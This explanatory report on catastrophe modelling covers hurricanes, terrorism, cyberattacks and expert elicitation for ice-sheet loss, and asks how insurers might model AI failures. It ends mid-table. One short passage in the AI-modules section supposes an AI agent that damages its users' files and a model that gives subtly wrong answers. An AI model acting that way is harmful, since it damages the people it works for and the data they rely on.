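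At least 11 insurers became insolvent after Andrew, and Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites an industry count of at least 16. Catastrophe models soon became standard. However, AIR's successful estimate tested only the parts of its model that turn wind into insured damage, because the company already knew the storm's track and strength. AIR's catalogue contained Florida hurricanes that would cost more than $40 billion, but no one could tell from Andrew whether to expect one every century or every thousand years.

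Past losses are more useful if analysts first adjust them to today's prices and levels of development. *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) fitted several statistical curves to adjusted hurricane damage from 1900 to 1999 and compared their predictions with later storms. All the curves did well for damage above $50 billion. Two common choices, the lognormal and the log-logistic, underestimated the probability of damage above $100 billion, while the log-Cauchy tended to overestimate the probability of damage above $150 billion. Even with a century of adjusted losses, the estimate for the worst storms depended heavily on the choice of curve.

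### Four steps from a storm to a claim

Catastrophe models have four main modules, which Clark and colleagues describe in the order they run. The first is a catalogue of simulated events, which lists each hurricane's landfall point, peak wind speed, radius of maximum winds and annual rate. All the hurricane models approved in Florida start from the same federal database of Atlantic storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s (Heitfield, *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, 2026). Modellers adjust these records differently, and some give less weight to older storms. They then simulate many more storms than the record contains. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reinsures home insurers, uses models that simulate between 50,000 and 300,000 years (*2026 Ratemaking Formula Report*, 2026). Vendors also offer a separate set of event rates for the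 next five years, because Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls over decades.

The second module calculates the wind speed at each insured building. Meteorologists have well-established formulas for hurricane winds over water. Inland, rougher ground slows the wind and there are few reliable measurements from past storms, so modellers rely partly on judgement. In 2011 new research on how hurricanes weaken over land led the vendor RMS to raise its risk estimates for central Florida. RMS also lowered its estimates for some coastal areas, such as Miami-Dade (Insurance Journal, 2011).

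The third module turns wind speed into damage. For each type of building, a damage curve gives the repair cost at each wind speed as a share of the replacement cost. Modellers have adjusted some curves to fit insurers' claims from Florida and the other Gulf states. But a model contains thousands of curves for buildings of different materials, uses and ages, and Clark and colleagues report that most rest on expert judgement.

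The last module applies the terms of each policy. Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to replace, and the owner pays the first $8,000 of any repair bill (invented figures). If a storm causes 10% damage, the repairs cost $40,000 and the insurer pays $32,000. The module also has to account for the same wind damaging similar houses differently. Suppose damage to two of these houses averages 2%, or $8,000 each. The insurer pays nothing if both have exactly 2% damage, but pays $8,000 if one is undamaged and the other has 4% damage.

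Adding up the payments for every building gives the insurer's loss from one storm. Repeating this for every storm in the catalogue produces an event table, which lists each storm's rate and loss.

### Reading an event table

Real event tables can have tens of thousands of rows. The invented one below has three.

| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | $1 billion | $20 million |
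| B | 0.005 | $5 billion | $25 million |
| C | 0.001 | $40 billion | $40 million |

The average annual loss is the expected loss per year. Here it is $85 million, the sum of the last column. Insurers often base their prices on this average.

The 1-in-250-year loss has an annual exceedance probability of 0.4%. To find it, the analyst starts with the largest event and adds up the rates until the total is at least 0.004. Event C contributes 0.001, and adding B brings the total to 0.006, so the 1-in-250-year loss is $5 billion. This calculation ignores years with more than one event, which are very rare at these rates. American insurers and regulators use this figure to decide how much capital and reinsurance a company needs, while European regulators use the 1-in-200-year loss.

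Tail value at risk is the average loss in the years beyond such a point, in this case the worst 0.4% of years. Event C accounts for a quarter of those years and B for the rest, so the average is 0.25 × $40 billion + 0.75 × $5 billion = $13.75 billion. This measure reflects how bad the worst years are, whereas the 1-in-250-year loss would still be $5 billion if event C cost $400 billion. But Clark and colleagues caution that it uses the least reliable part of the loss curve.

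All three measures depend on C's rate, which is the hardest to estimate. The next table shows how they change if that rate is higher than the modeller thought.

| Annual rate of event C | Average annual loss | 1-in-250-year loss | Tail value at risk (worst 0.4% of years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $85 million | $5 billion | $13.75 billion |
| 0.002 | $125 million | $5 billion | $22.5 billion |
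| 0.005 | $245 million | $40 billion | $40 billion |

Doubling C's rate doesn't change the 1-in-250-year loss, but it jumps from $5 billion to $40 billion once the rate reaches 0.004. A fivefold error in A's rate would add $80 million to the average annual loss and would not change the other two measures.

An insurer would probably also notice an error in A's rate, because a century of records would contain about ten such events instead of two. The same records would help much less with C's rate. The chance of a century without C is 90% if its rate is 0.001 and 61% if its rate is 0.005, so seeing no such event barely helps to distinguish the two rates.

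The problem is worse for a reinsurer that covers only losses above $5 billion. It pays nothing for A or B, so its expected annual payment is 0.001 × $35 billion = $35 million. If C's rate is really 0.005, the expected payment is $175 million, and a price based on the lower rate reflects only a fifth of it. *What do we really know about US hurricane risk in 2020* (Ranger and Niehoerster, 2013) reports a similar pattern in a simplified model of Florida. In its most severe scenario for the 2020s, the 1-in-250-year loss rose by 50%, while average annual losses could change more moderately.

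### The same buildings in four models

Vendors rarely publish results that outsiders can compare, but some public insurers do. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives results from four commercial models for the same set of about 293,000 structures insured as of November 2025. The figures below cover hurricanes and severe thunderstorms and use the vendors' near-term rates.

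| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-250-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | $491 million | $4.9 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.4 billion |
| RMS | $413 million | $4.2 billion | $11.1 billion | $21.0 billion |
| Impact Forecasting | $345 million | $3.6 billion | $9.5 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Cotality | $325 million | $3.5 billion | $9.3 billion | $14.6 billion |

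Verisk's figures are 39% to 53% higher than Cotality's. Texas law requires the association to have enough funding to cover at least its 1-in-50-year loss, so the choice of model could change the requirement by about $1.4 billion.

Heitfield compared seven models approved in Florida and attributes the differences mainly to the modellers' assumptions and judgements, since they all had much the same data. Some of the disagreement is about how much a given hurricane would cost insurers, rather than how often hurricanes strike. RMS and Verisk estimate that insurers would lose about $100 billion if Hurricane Andrew struck on the same track today, while Karen Clark's present company estimates $70 billion, according to Insurance Journal.

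The spread between models can also understate the uncertainty, because the vendors use the same storm record and a flaw in it could push all their results in the same direction. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (Weinkle and Pielke, 2017) compared five Florida wind models and found that the 95% confidence bands for the 100-year hurricane ranged from $33 billion to $192 billion. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) cites this comparison.

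Florida's fund handles the disagreement by taking a weighted average of six models. It ranks them by the average annual loss each gives for the fund, then assigns weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. This limits the influence of the highest and lowest models, which is sensible if they are mistaken, but it would also give little weight to an outlier that was right.

Homeowners pay for some of this uncertainty. Heitfield estimates that if the Florida models had differed by 10% less in 2021, a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90 a year. This may be because insurers charge extra when they are unsure of the odds, or because they choose the more pessimistic models to justify higher prices to the regulator.

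### Who checks the models

*Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* (Pielke, Dowton and colleagues) summarises a 1997 description by the rating agency Moody's of how people evaluated catastrophe models. Evaluators examined the input data, varied the parameters to see how the results changed, compared models with one another, and read the modellers' résumés. None of these steps compares a model's results with actual losses.

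Heitfield considers Florida's review of hurricane models probably the most rigorous in the United States. The state set up the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, and insurers can use a hurricane model to support their prices only if the commission has accepted it. The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model submission addresses each of the commission's standards, which include reproducing losses from known hurricanes and analysing uncertainty. The commission also sends experts to inspect the models, and its *CoreLogic/Cotality Professional Team Report* (2025) records a four-day audit that April.

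The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2026) acknowledges that the association has not directly verified its four models and relies instead on the vendors' documents and Florida submissions. The broker Aon, which supplied the Texas results, has not tried to verify the models independently either, and warns that the loss data for calibrating them are "very sparse".

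Many insurers lack the staff to do much of their own model checking. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* cites an Aon survey in which only 27% of institutions had a dedicated team for evaluating models. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Capital is doing what catastrophe models can’t* (2026), a December 2025 report by Bermuda's insurance regulator found gaps in the models' output and in how companies use it. *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running* (Green, 2026) reports that insurers and brokers still rely on third parties to explain the results.

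In one of the few public tests, Dusseau and colleagues compared flood models with claims paid by the federal flood insurance programme between 1978 and 2024, adjusted for inflation and growth. The models' average annual loss was $1.80 per $1,000 of cover, and the claims averaged $1.74. The close match depends partly on the period, since claims from 2000 onwards average $2.37. The comparison also leaves out losses rarer than 1 in 150 years, because the record contains none. These make up nearly a third of the models' full average annual loss. The study also found that one vendor's flood estimate for Florida was about one-thirteenth of Verisk's.

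Claims from hurricanes since Andrew have helped vendors refine their damage curves, as Clark explained in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). RMS revises its Atlantic hurricane model every two years, according to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024). Such revisions can change the estimated losses as much as changes in the insured property do. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the value of the Texas association's insured property grew by 12%. Impact Forecasting's estimate of the 1-in-1,000-year loss rose by 9.5% using the same version of its model, while Cotality's fell by 5.4% using a new version.

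New insurance claims do much less to improve the estimated rates of the rarest storms. Clark and colleagues note that models typically don't produce confidence bands around their loss curves.

### Building the modules for AI

An AI catastrophe model would also begin with a catalogue of events, which is the hardest module to build. Hurricane modellers can move Andrew 50 miles north, so that it hits Miami directly and costs insurers more than $200 billion, because they understand the atmosphere well enough to know that such a storm is possible. Engineers could similarly use an engineering description of a foundation model provider's service to work out which customers would lose access if a particular data centre or software update failed, then vary the location and duration of the outage.

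Modellers have nothing comparable to hurricane physics for simulating an updated AI model that starts giving subtly wrong answers, or an AI agent that damages its users' files. Engineers can imagine examples, but they have no theory that sets limits on what can happen or how often. Deliberate attacks are even harder to model, because attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences.

The catalogue would also go out of date quickly. According to *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, a major catastrophe model often takes more than two years to develop. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

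The second module would need to replace wind speed with a measure of how severely an event affects each firm. For an outage, that could be the number of hours the firm goes without service, after allowing for any backup provider. Providers and their customers could supply much of this data from their logs. For wrong answers, it could be the share of a firm's tasks that go wrong. Testers could estimate this by running a sample of the firm's tasks on the faulty model, but they would first have to know about the fault.

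Insurers could start mapping their exposure now by asking each policyholder which AI models it uses, for which tasks, what backup it has, and how much of its income depends on those models. An insurer that knows only how much premium it collects from AI users is in much the same position as hurricane insurers were before Hurricane Andrew. Indirect use is harder to map, since a firm may not know which provider's model its accounting software runs on. Unlike the location of a building, a firm's choice of provider can also change between policy renewals.

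Even a rough map of which policyholders depend on which AI provider would be useful. Clark and colleagues describe a method that needs no data on past events. An insurer adds up the insured values in one region and multiplies the total by the share that a single event might destroy. For AI, the insurer could group policies by provider instead of region. Suppose 300 policyholders depend on the same provider and each policy pays up to $10 million (invented figures). One failure could cost the insurer at most $3 billion, or $600 million if claims averaged 20% of the limit across the 300 policies.

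Damage curves are also feasible for outages, because a firm could switch off its AI systems in a drill and measure how much work it loses in an hour or a day. Wrong answers would need separate curves for different tasks, since the same error might do no damage in a draft email and serious damage in a drug prescription. Rough curves based on expert judgement would be a reasonable start, as hurricane modellers still depend on them. But hurricane modellers have had decades of claims to correct their curves, and AI insurers have very few. For the most extreme AI disasters, such as those that kill large numbers of people, there is no data to fit a curve to.

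The financial module would need the least new work. Deductibles and limits involve the same arithmetic whatever causes the loss, as long as the policy is clear about which AI failures it covers.

With these pieces, an insurer could do for a provider outage roughly what AIR did for Andrew, and estimate the loss within hours. It still could not calculate a credible 1-in-250-year loss. If event C were a week-long failure of the largest provider, it would determine that loss at any rate of 0.004 a year or more. After four years without such a failure, the upper bound on the rate is 0.75 a year, almost 200 times that threshold. But an insurer can limit how many of its policies depend on one provider without knowing the rate, much as underwriters once did with pins on a map.

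## Terrorism and cyberattack: modelling opponents who adapt

Catastrophe modellers turned to deliberate attacks after 11 September 2001. The mathematician Gordon Woo designed the first terrorism model at the vendor RMS. According to his *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, supply and demand set the price of terrorism cover before the attacks, and insurers controlled the risk by surveying sites and limiting how much they insured in one place.

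The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $35.6 billion in 2005 prices. Mitchell and Silke write in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (2023) that nobody had modelled the concentration of insured value in central Manhattan. The loss from property damage and business interruption alone was about 20 times that of the next costliest attack on their list, a bomb near London's NatWest tower.

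According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, insurers then generally stopped covering terrorism because they judged the possible losses too high for the premiums they charged. Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the cost of attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. Modelling companies released their first terrorism models the same year.

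### Targets, weapons and frequency

A terrorism model has the same modules as a hurricane model, but its event catalogue lists attacks instead of storms. Each entry combines a target with a weapon. The expected yearly loss is

λ × Σₛ p(s) × L(s).

Here λ is the yearly rate of successful attacks, p(s) is the share of attacks that take the form s (such as a truck bomb at a particular station), and L(s) is the loss if that attack happens. Modellers estimate each quantity differently, and λ is by far the hardest.

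Estimating L(s) is mostly engineering. Modellers draw rings or a grid around the explosion and assume less damage farther away, and the more detailed models adjust for each building's height and construction. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, calls this an objective technical problem of a kind that natural-hazard modellers routinely solve. In 2003, for example, a car bomb in Jakarta went off about 25 metres short of the Marriott Hotel's entrance. Blast modelling suggested that the damage would have cost about one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the entrance.

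To estimate p(s), modellers have to consider what attackers want. According to Insurance Journal, RMS built its 2002 model on game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other's choices, and consulted senior US officials. As an example with invented figures, suppose attackers want to do as much damage as possible. An attack on a government building has a 50% chance of success and would cause $100 million of damage if it succeeded, so its expected damage is $50 million. An attack on a hotel has a 60% chance and would cause $60 million, so its expected damage is $36 million, and the attackers choose the government building. If new guards cut the chance of success there to 20%, its expected damage falls to $20 million and the attackers switch to the hotel. The guards have therefore reduced the expected damage from $50 million to $36 million, but a model that assumed the attackers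 would keep the same target would put it at $20 million.

Woo gives a real example of terrorists adapting to stronger defences. The United States strengthened or moved many of its embassies after the bombings in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998. In November 2003 terrorists in Istanbul scouted the well-protected American embassy but bombed the British consulate and a bank's offices instead.

Mitchell and Silke compare the three models that insurers mainly use, working from the vendors' technical documents. (Mitchell works for the broker Guy Carpenter, which owns one of them, Sunstone.)

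| Model | Possible targets | Where it estimates probabilities | Smallest bomb | Basis for attack probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstone | About 1.3 million | Worldwide | Under 25 kg | Weighted record of past attacks, adjusted by experts |
| RMS | About 7,000 | Major cities in seven countries | 272 kg | Past attacks, the difficulty of each weapon, and rankings of cities and targets |
| Touchstone | About 300,000 | United States | 226 kg | Experts from the FBI, CIA and other agencies, plus past attacks |

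Of the three models, only Sunstone includes shootings and truck attacks, which have been common in Western countries. The other two leave out small attacks because these are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. This is reasonable for a reinsurer, but it means the models estimate rates for different sets of attacks.

Sunstone's frequency calculation gives more weight to recent attacks. An attack in the past five years counts as 0.65, one from 5 to 10 years ago as 0.25, one from 10 to 25 years ago as 0.08, and an older one as 0.02. If a region's record has two small bombings of police stations, one recent and one almost 30 years old, that combination of attack type and target scores 0.65 + 0.02 = 0.67. The modellers use these scores to divide a total based on the number of attacks in the region in the latest year. Experts can then raise or lower each result by up to 20%. Older attacks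 count for less because they are poor evidence about current groups, but the choice of weights is a judgement.

For Touchstone, teams of experts use the Delphi method, a structured way of turning their opinions into probabilities. They break each kind of plot into steps and estimate each step's chance of success and the time, skill and resources it needs. RMS uses a similar tree of steps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which have almost no historical record.

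### A radiological bomb in Atlanta

The US Treasury uses loss estimates without estimates of frequency. Every year it sends insurers in the federal terrorism programme a "data call", which since 2017 has included a detailed imaginary attack. The 2024 question, which *Dark Speculation* reprints, describes a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies the size of the bomb, the wind and the contaminated area. Insurers had to report what they would lose from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, assuming that every employee in the zone needed medical care, but they were not asked how likely the attack was.

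The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) puts insured losses in the bomb scenario at about $10.1 billion, of which the federal government would pay about $4.5 billion. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of any further loss. Large and medium-sized American insurers reported $3.6 billion in losses, all within their deductibles, so they would receive no federal money. Captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover themselves, reported $5.8 billion, and the government would pay about three-quarters of it. Congress could use this result to decide whether the deductibles fall on the right firms, and it would be equally useful whether such a bomb were a once-a-century event or far rarer.

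An insurer can use its own answer in a similar way. If the attack would bankrupt it, it can buy reinsurance or cover fewer buildings in central Atlanta. It can also work out how rare such attacks must be for its premiums to cover the expected loss. Suppose the attack would cost the insurer $200 million and it collects $400,000 a year for the risk (invented figures). Such attacks must then happen at most once every 500 years on average. An underwriter who has no idea of the true rate may still be able to say whether once in 500 years seems too low.

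The scenarios are incomplete because the Treasury excludes small insurers from the exercise and usually leaves out lawsuits, which made up about 12% of insured losses from the 2001 attacks. Leaving out how often attacks happen also doesn't make the loss estimates reliable. The Treasury separately used commercial models to simulate sabotage at Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant near New York, and estimated that nearly 392,000 workers would be injured. It noted that real nuclear accidents had caused far fewer casualties than the models' estimates, and warned readers not to treat modelled results as rigid estimates.

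### Shared software and cloud providers

Distance limits the damage from a bomb, but a cyberattack can disable firms anywhere in the world that rely on the same supplier. Modellers therefore look for single points of failure, meaning providers or programs whose failure would stop many firms at once. Foundation model providers could become single points of failure too.

In the scenario set out in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists blow up a cargo plane above data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. A quarter of the cloud service returns after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, another after 72, and the rest after a week, so the average interruption is about three days. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that insured losses would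 be about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion from cyber policies and only about $1.6 billion from the explosion.

To estimate cyber losses, the Treasury told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever provider would cost that insurer most. If insurers chose different providers, the $12.9 billion total combines outages that would not happen together. If the individual estimates are right, the total is an upper limit on what one provider's failure would cost these insurers. A regulator that wanted to know the loss from a particular provider's failure would have to name that provider.

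Cyber catastrophe models also estimate how often scenarios like this one would happen. The Treasury ran one such model 10,000 times, with three attacks, on portfolios built from insurers' data. The certificate authority in the table is a company that vouches for the identity of websites and other systems so that browsers and business software trust them.

| Attack | Insurers in the portfolio | Average annual loss | Shortest return period with a reported loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
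|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email provider | 23 small | $20.5 million | $51.6 million (1 in 20 years) | Over $1.7 billion |
| Mass cancellation of certificates at a leading authority | 13 larger | $117.8 million | $1.6 billion (1 in 50 years) | $13.9 billion |
| Self-spreading ransomware in an operating system | 61 of all sizes | $238.9 million | $3.3 billion (1 in 100 years) | $49.2 billion |

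The portfolios differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. In the operating-system scenario, the modelled loss is zero at the 1-in-50-year level and $49.2 billion at the 1-in-1,000-year level. The average annual loss therefore depends entirely on the rate of an event that, in the model, occurs less than once in 50 years.

The Treasury names the 2017 WannaCry worm as a similar attack. WannaCry infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries and caused an estimated $4 billion in economic losses, of which insurers paid about $60 million. The modelled 1-in-100-year loss is about 55 times that insured loss. The model could still be right, because the simulated worm reaches most users of the affected system and the portfolio reflects policies in force in 2024, but its most important results remain untested. Accidents such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update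 crashed computers around the world, can help modellers estimate the damage from a shared failure, but not how often attackers will cause one.

### A $3.5 trillion scenario

The best-known cyber scenario is an attack on a major financial payments system, which the London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) modelled with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. These figures measure lost economic output compared with a forecast, so they are far larger than anything insurers would pay. The worldwide cyber insurance market collected only a little over $9 billion in premiums in the year before the study.

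The $3.5 trillion is an average of the losses at three severities, weighted by probability. Lloyd's didn't state the middle loss in its announcement, but the other figures imply about $9 trillion.

| Severity | Stated chance in five years | Stated return period | Five-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | 30 years | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | 200 years | About $9 trillion (implied) |
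| Extreme | 0.12% | 1,000 years | $16 trillion |

The two middle columns are inconsistent. An event with a return period of 30 years has about a 16% chance of occurring in five years. The stated 3.32% is close to its chance in a single year. The other two rows have the same problem. Lloyd's multiplies the losses by the stated probabilities to get an expected loss of $140 billion. If those probabilities are yearly, the expected loss over five years is almost five times as large.

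The $3.5 trillion figure is unaffected, because it depends only on how likely the three severities are relative to one another. Like the Atlanta estimate, it is a conditional loss, which assumes the attack has happened, and anyone quoting it should say so. Lloyd's recommends using such scenarios to test contingency plans and think about plausible futures, rather than to predict individual outcomes accurately.

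### Why attack rates may not stay put

Guy Carpenter's 2002 study of terrorism modelling, written by Major, pointed out that storms don't change course when somebody builds a seawall, according to Insurance Journal. Major's *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* identifies human intelligence and intent as what separates terrorism from other catastrophes. Woo agreed at the time, saying little more than a year after the 2001 attacks that the probabilistic approach used for natural catastrophes was "simply not up to the challenge", according to CFO magazine.

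Game theory deals directly with attackers who switch targets. Changes in the overall attack rate, λ, are harder to handle, because the rate responds to defences and can respond to the estimate itself. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a major attack at 5% a year, and this estimate prompts the government to reduce it to 1% (invented figures). The chance of ten years without an attack would be 60% at the original rate and 90% at the lower one, so a decade without an attack is weak evidence of whether the forecast prompted useful action or was too high all along. Earthquake forecasters also wait a long time for evidence, but their forecasts don't affect how often earthquakes happen.

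Woo replies that government responses make the frequency of attacks easier to limit. Nobody can stop the next hurricane, but after a major terrorist attack governments tighten borders, pass laws and spend more on security. Major attacks therefore don't follow a Poisson process, and Woo sees only an exceedingly slight chance of three or more separate ones in a year. A Poisson process averaging one a year would produce three or more in about 8% of years. Large plots also take months or years to organise, which gives the authorities time to find them. Woo expected records of foiled and failed plots to narrow the range of plausible rates.

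Woo also argues that terrorists are rational enough to model, since game theory requires only that people act consistently on their preferences, whatever those are. In 2004 investigators found al-Qaeda's surveillance files on financial buildings in New York and Washington, which recorded changes in security and possible structural weaknesses. Woo thought al-Qaeda's method closely resembled the way analysts choose targets for their models.

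This is good evidence about p(s) but weaker evidence about λ. Mitchell and Silke object that the attack databases mostly record plots that succeeded to some degree, and that without secret intelligence nobody can tell how many the police stopped. To use invented figures, suppose there are 20 plots a year and the police stop 95% of them, so one succeeds. If the police stop only 90%, two succeed, so a small change in their performance doubles the number of successful attacks. A modeller who sees only successful attacks cannot tell whether a rise came from more plots or worse policing.

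RMS, which sells a terrorism risk model, has been more confident. Its *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* argued that better models and more openness about counter-terrorism had made it possible to quantify the risk with growing certainty. Mitchell and Silke suspect that insurers find the existing models good enough because few of them understand terrorism well and there have been few major losses since 2001.

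### Leaving the frequency to governments

Even Woo accepted that insurers might need a government safety net against attacks on several major targets at once. The American programme provides one without needing a reliable estimate of the attack rate, λ. In the Atlanta and Ashburn scenarios, the Treasury would recover 140% of its payments through surcharges on commercial policyholders. The government would in effect lend the money and set much of the price of cover after the attack, when the loss is known. It also has secret intelligence and, unlike insurers, can change the attack rate through policing.

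Britain reached a similar arrangement earlier. After an IRA bomb did about £800 million of damage in London in 1992, major European reinsurers announced they would exclude terrorism from standard policies. The government then agreed to meet 90% of future claims that the collected premiums didn't cover.

Insurers can also limit what they promise to pay, for example by capping their exposure to one building or provider. But American states don't let insurers exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, and the benefits set by state law are the only limit on what insurers owe injured employees. The US government programme stops at $100 billion a year, while RMS has modelled nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks costing up to $625 billion.

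The US federal terrorism insurance programme is poorly suited to cyberattacks, because the Treasury must certify an attack as terrorism before the government pays. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure, and proposes a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. The existing programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

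Even if a government takes on the risk, deciding how much to spend on prevention still depends on how often attacks occur. Moving the risk can also hide a shift in who is harmed. Woo expected better security at insured buildings to push attacks towards public transport, and commuters were the victims in Madrid in 2004. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) describes how the terrorists who attacked London in 2005 also chose its transport system over better-defended targets. When attacks shift in this way, an insurer's losses could fall while the public remains in as much danger as before.

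### Attackers with changing tools

People who misuse AI can switch tools as well as targets. Suppose criminals use the most capable AI model in 100 attempts a year at a serious attack, and 10% succeed (invented figures). The developer then adds safeguards that stop 90 of the attempts. If the criminals behind those 90 attempts gave up, the number of successful attacks would fall from ten to one. If they all moved to a weaker model that gave them a 6% chance, it would fall only to about six. To estimate how much a safeguard reduces successful attacks, an analyst needs to know which other models are available and how much less they would help an attacker.

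Woo argued that governments can hold down the rate of major attacks because the plots take a long time to organise and are therefore likely to be discovered. AI could also undermine this argument. If it let smaller groups prepare attacks faster, there could be more plots and the police could catch a smaller share. In the earlier example, if the number of plots rose from 20 to 40 a year and the share stopped fell from 95% to 90%, successful attacks would rise from one a year to four. Defenders will have better tools too, and the record of past terrorism doesn't show which side will gain more.

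Sunstone's method would respond slowly to such a change. It gives an attack from four years ago the same weight as one from last month. Its 20% limit on expert adjustments is sensible when groups and weapons change gradually, but a new model could easily change the frequency of some attacks by more than that.

Estimating the losses from a specified attack is a safer starting point, though AI can change these too. A given quantity of explosive does the same damage every year, but the damage from malware depends on how quickly it spreads and how quickly defenders repair their systems, and AI may speed up both. A regulator could still ask hospitals, banks and insurers each year what a fully specified AI-assisted attack would cost them, as the Treasury does for terrorism. It would need to update the scenario as the tools improved, and it should keep some details confidential, because a realistic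 description of a biological attack could help somebody carry it out.

AI developers also have records of failed attempts, which terrorism modellers seldom see. Their logs can show blocked requests and accounts closed for misuse, which are roughly equivalent to foiled plots. But criminals who run a downloadable model on their own computers don't appear in these logs, and strict safeguards on other models give them a reason to switch. If a developer sees fewer blocked requests, its attackers may have given up or moved to models it can't monitor.

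## Ice sheets: testing experts before trusting their estimates

Earthquake and terrorism modellers often rely on experts, but procedures such as SSHAC don't test how accurate the experts' estimates tend to be. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does, called the classical model by analogy with hypothesis testing in classical statistics. Analysts ask each expert a set of seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know, and give more weight to the experts who answer them well.

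*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the classical model to estimate how much ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea levels. Satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, and researchers had not settled how much processes such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs could speed up the loss. Coastal planners needed figures anyway, especially for the worst plausible outcomes.

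### Questions for 22 glaciologists

The team held two workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. For every quantity, each expert estimated a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. This meant choosing a value with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, one with an even chance either way, and one with a 5% chance that the truth is higher.

*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reprints one of the questions: how many millimetres will Greenland's meltwater add to sea level by 2100 if the world is then 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation? The glaciologists answered similar questions about snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea, for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates from 2050 to 2300 and with 2 °C or 5 °C of warming. Each glaciologist gave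 three numbers for each of these 72 quantities, 216 in total. Because the team fixed the warming in advance, the glaciologists didn't have to guess how much carbon dioxide people would emit or how strongly the climate would respond.

The experts also answered 16 seed questions about glaciology. An example from the team's previous study asks for the average yearly gain or loss of ice, in kilograms per square metre, across Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010. Few experts would know the figure, so the question tests whether they can judge how uncertain they are.

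### Scoring one expert

The three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the four bins. Write p for these expected shares, s for the shares that actually occur, and N for the number of seed questions. The mismatch between s and p is

I(s, p) = Σ s × ln(s/p),

and the test statistic is 2N × I(s, p). The table works this out for an invented expert who has answered ten seed questions.

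| Where the true answer fell | Expected share (p) | Number of answers | Observed share (s) | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 3 | 30% | 0.538 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 45% | 3 | 30% | −0.122 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 45% | 2 | 20% | −0.162 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 2 | 20% | 0.277 |
| Total | 100% | 10 | 100% | 0.531 |

The statistic is 2 × 10 × 0.531 ≈ 10.6. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a probability of about 0.014 that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This p-value is this expert's calibration score. It is low because half of the true answers fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, when only about one in ten should have.

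A second expert, with 1, 4, 4 and 1 answers in the four bins, has a statistic of 0.9 and a calibration score of 0.83, about 60 times the first expert's. But scoring experts on calibration alone would reward vague ranges. An expert whose ranges were so wide that they contained all ten answers, with five on each side of the medians, would still score 0.55.

The classical model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, analysts take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, then extend it by 10% at each end. The information score for the question is Σ p × ln(p/r), where r is the share of this interval that a bin covers. On an interval from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, score 1.15.

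An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score, but is zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. With such a cut-off, experts get the highest expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

### Who got the weight

The ice-sheet team set the cut-off at 0.01. The supplement by Bamber and colleagues gives scores for 20 of the 22 experts, because the other two had misread definitions or baseline figures. The table shows some of these scores, along with two ways of pooling the experts' estimates.

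| Expert or pool | Calibration score | Information score on the seeds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
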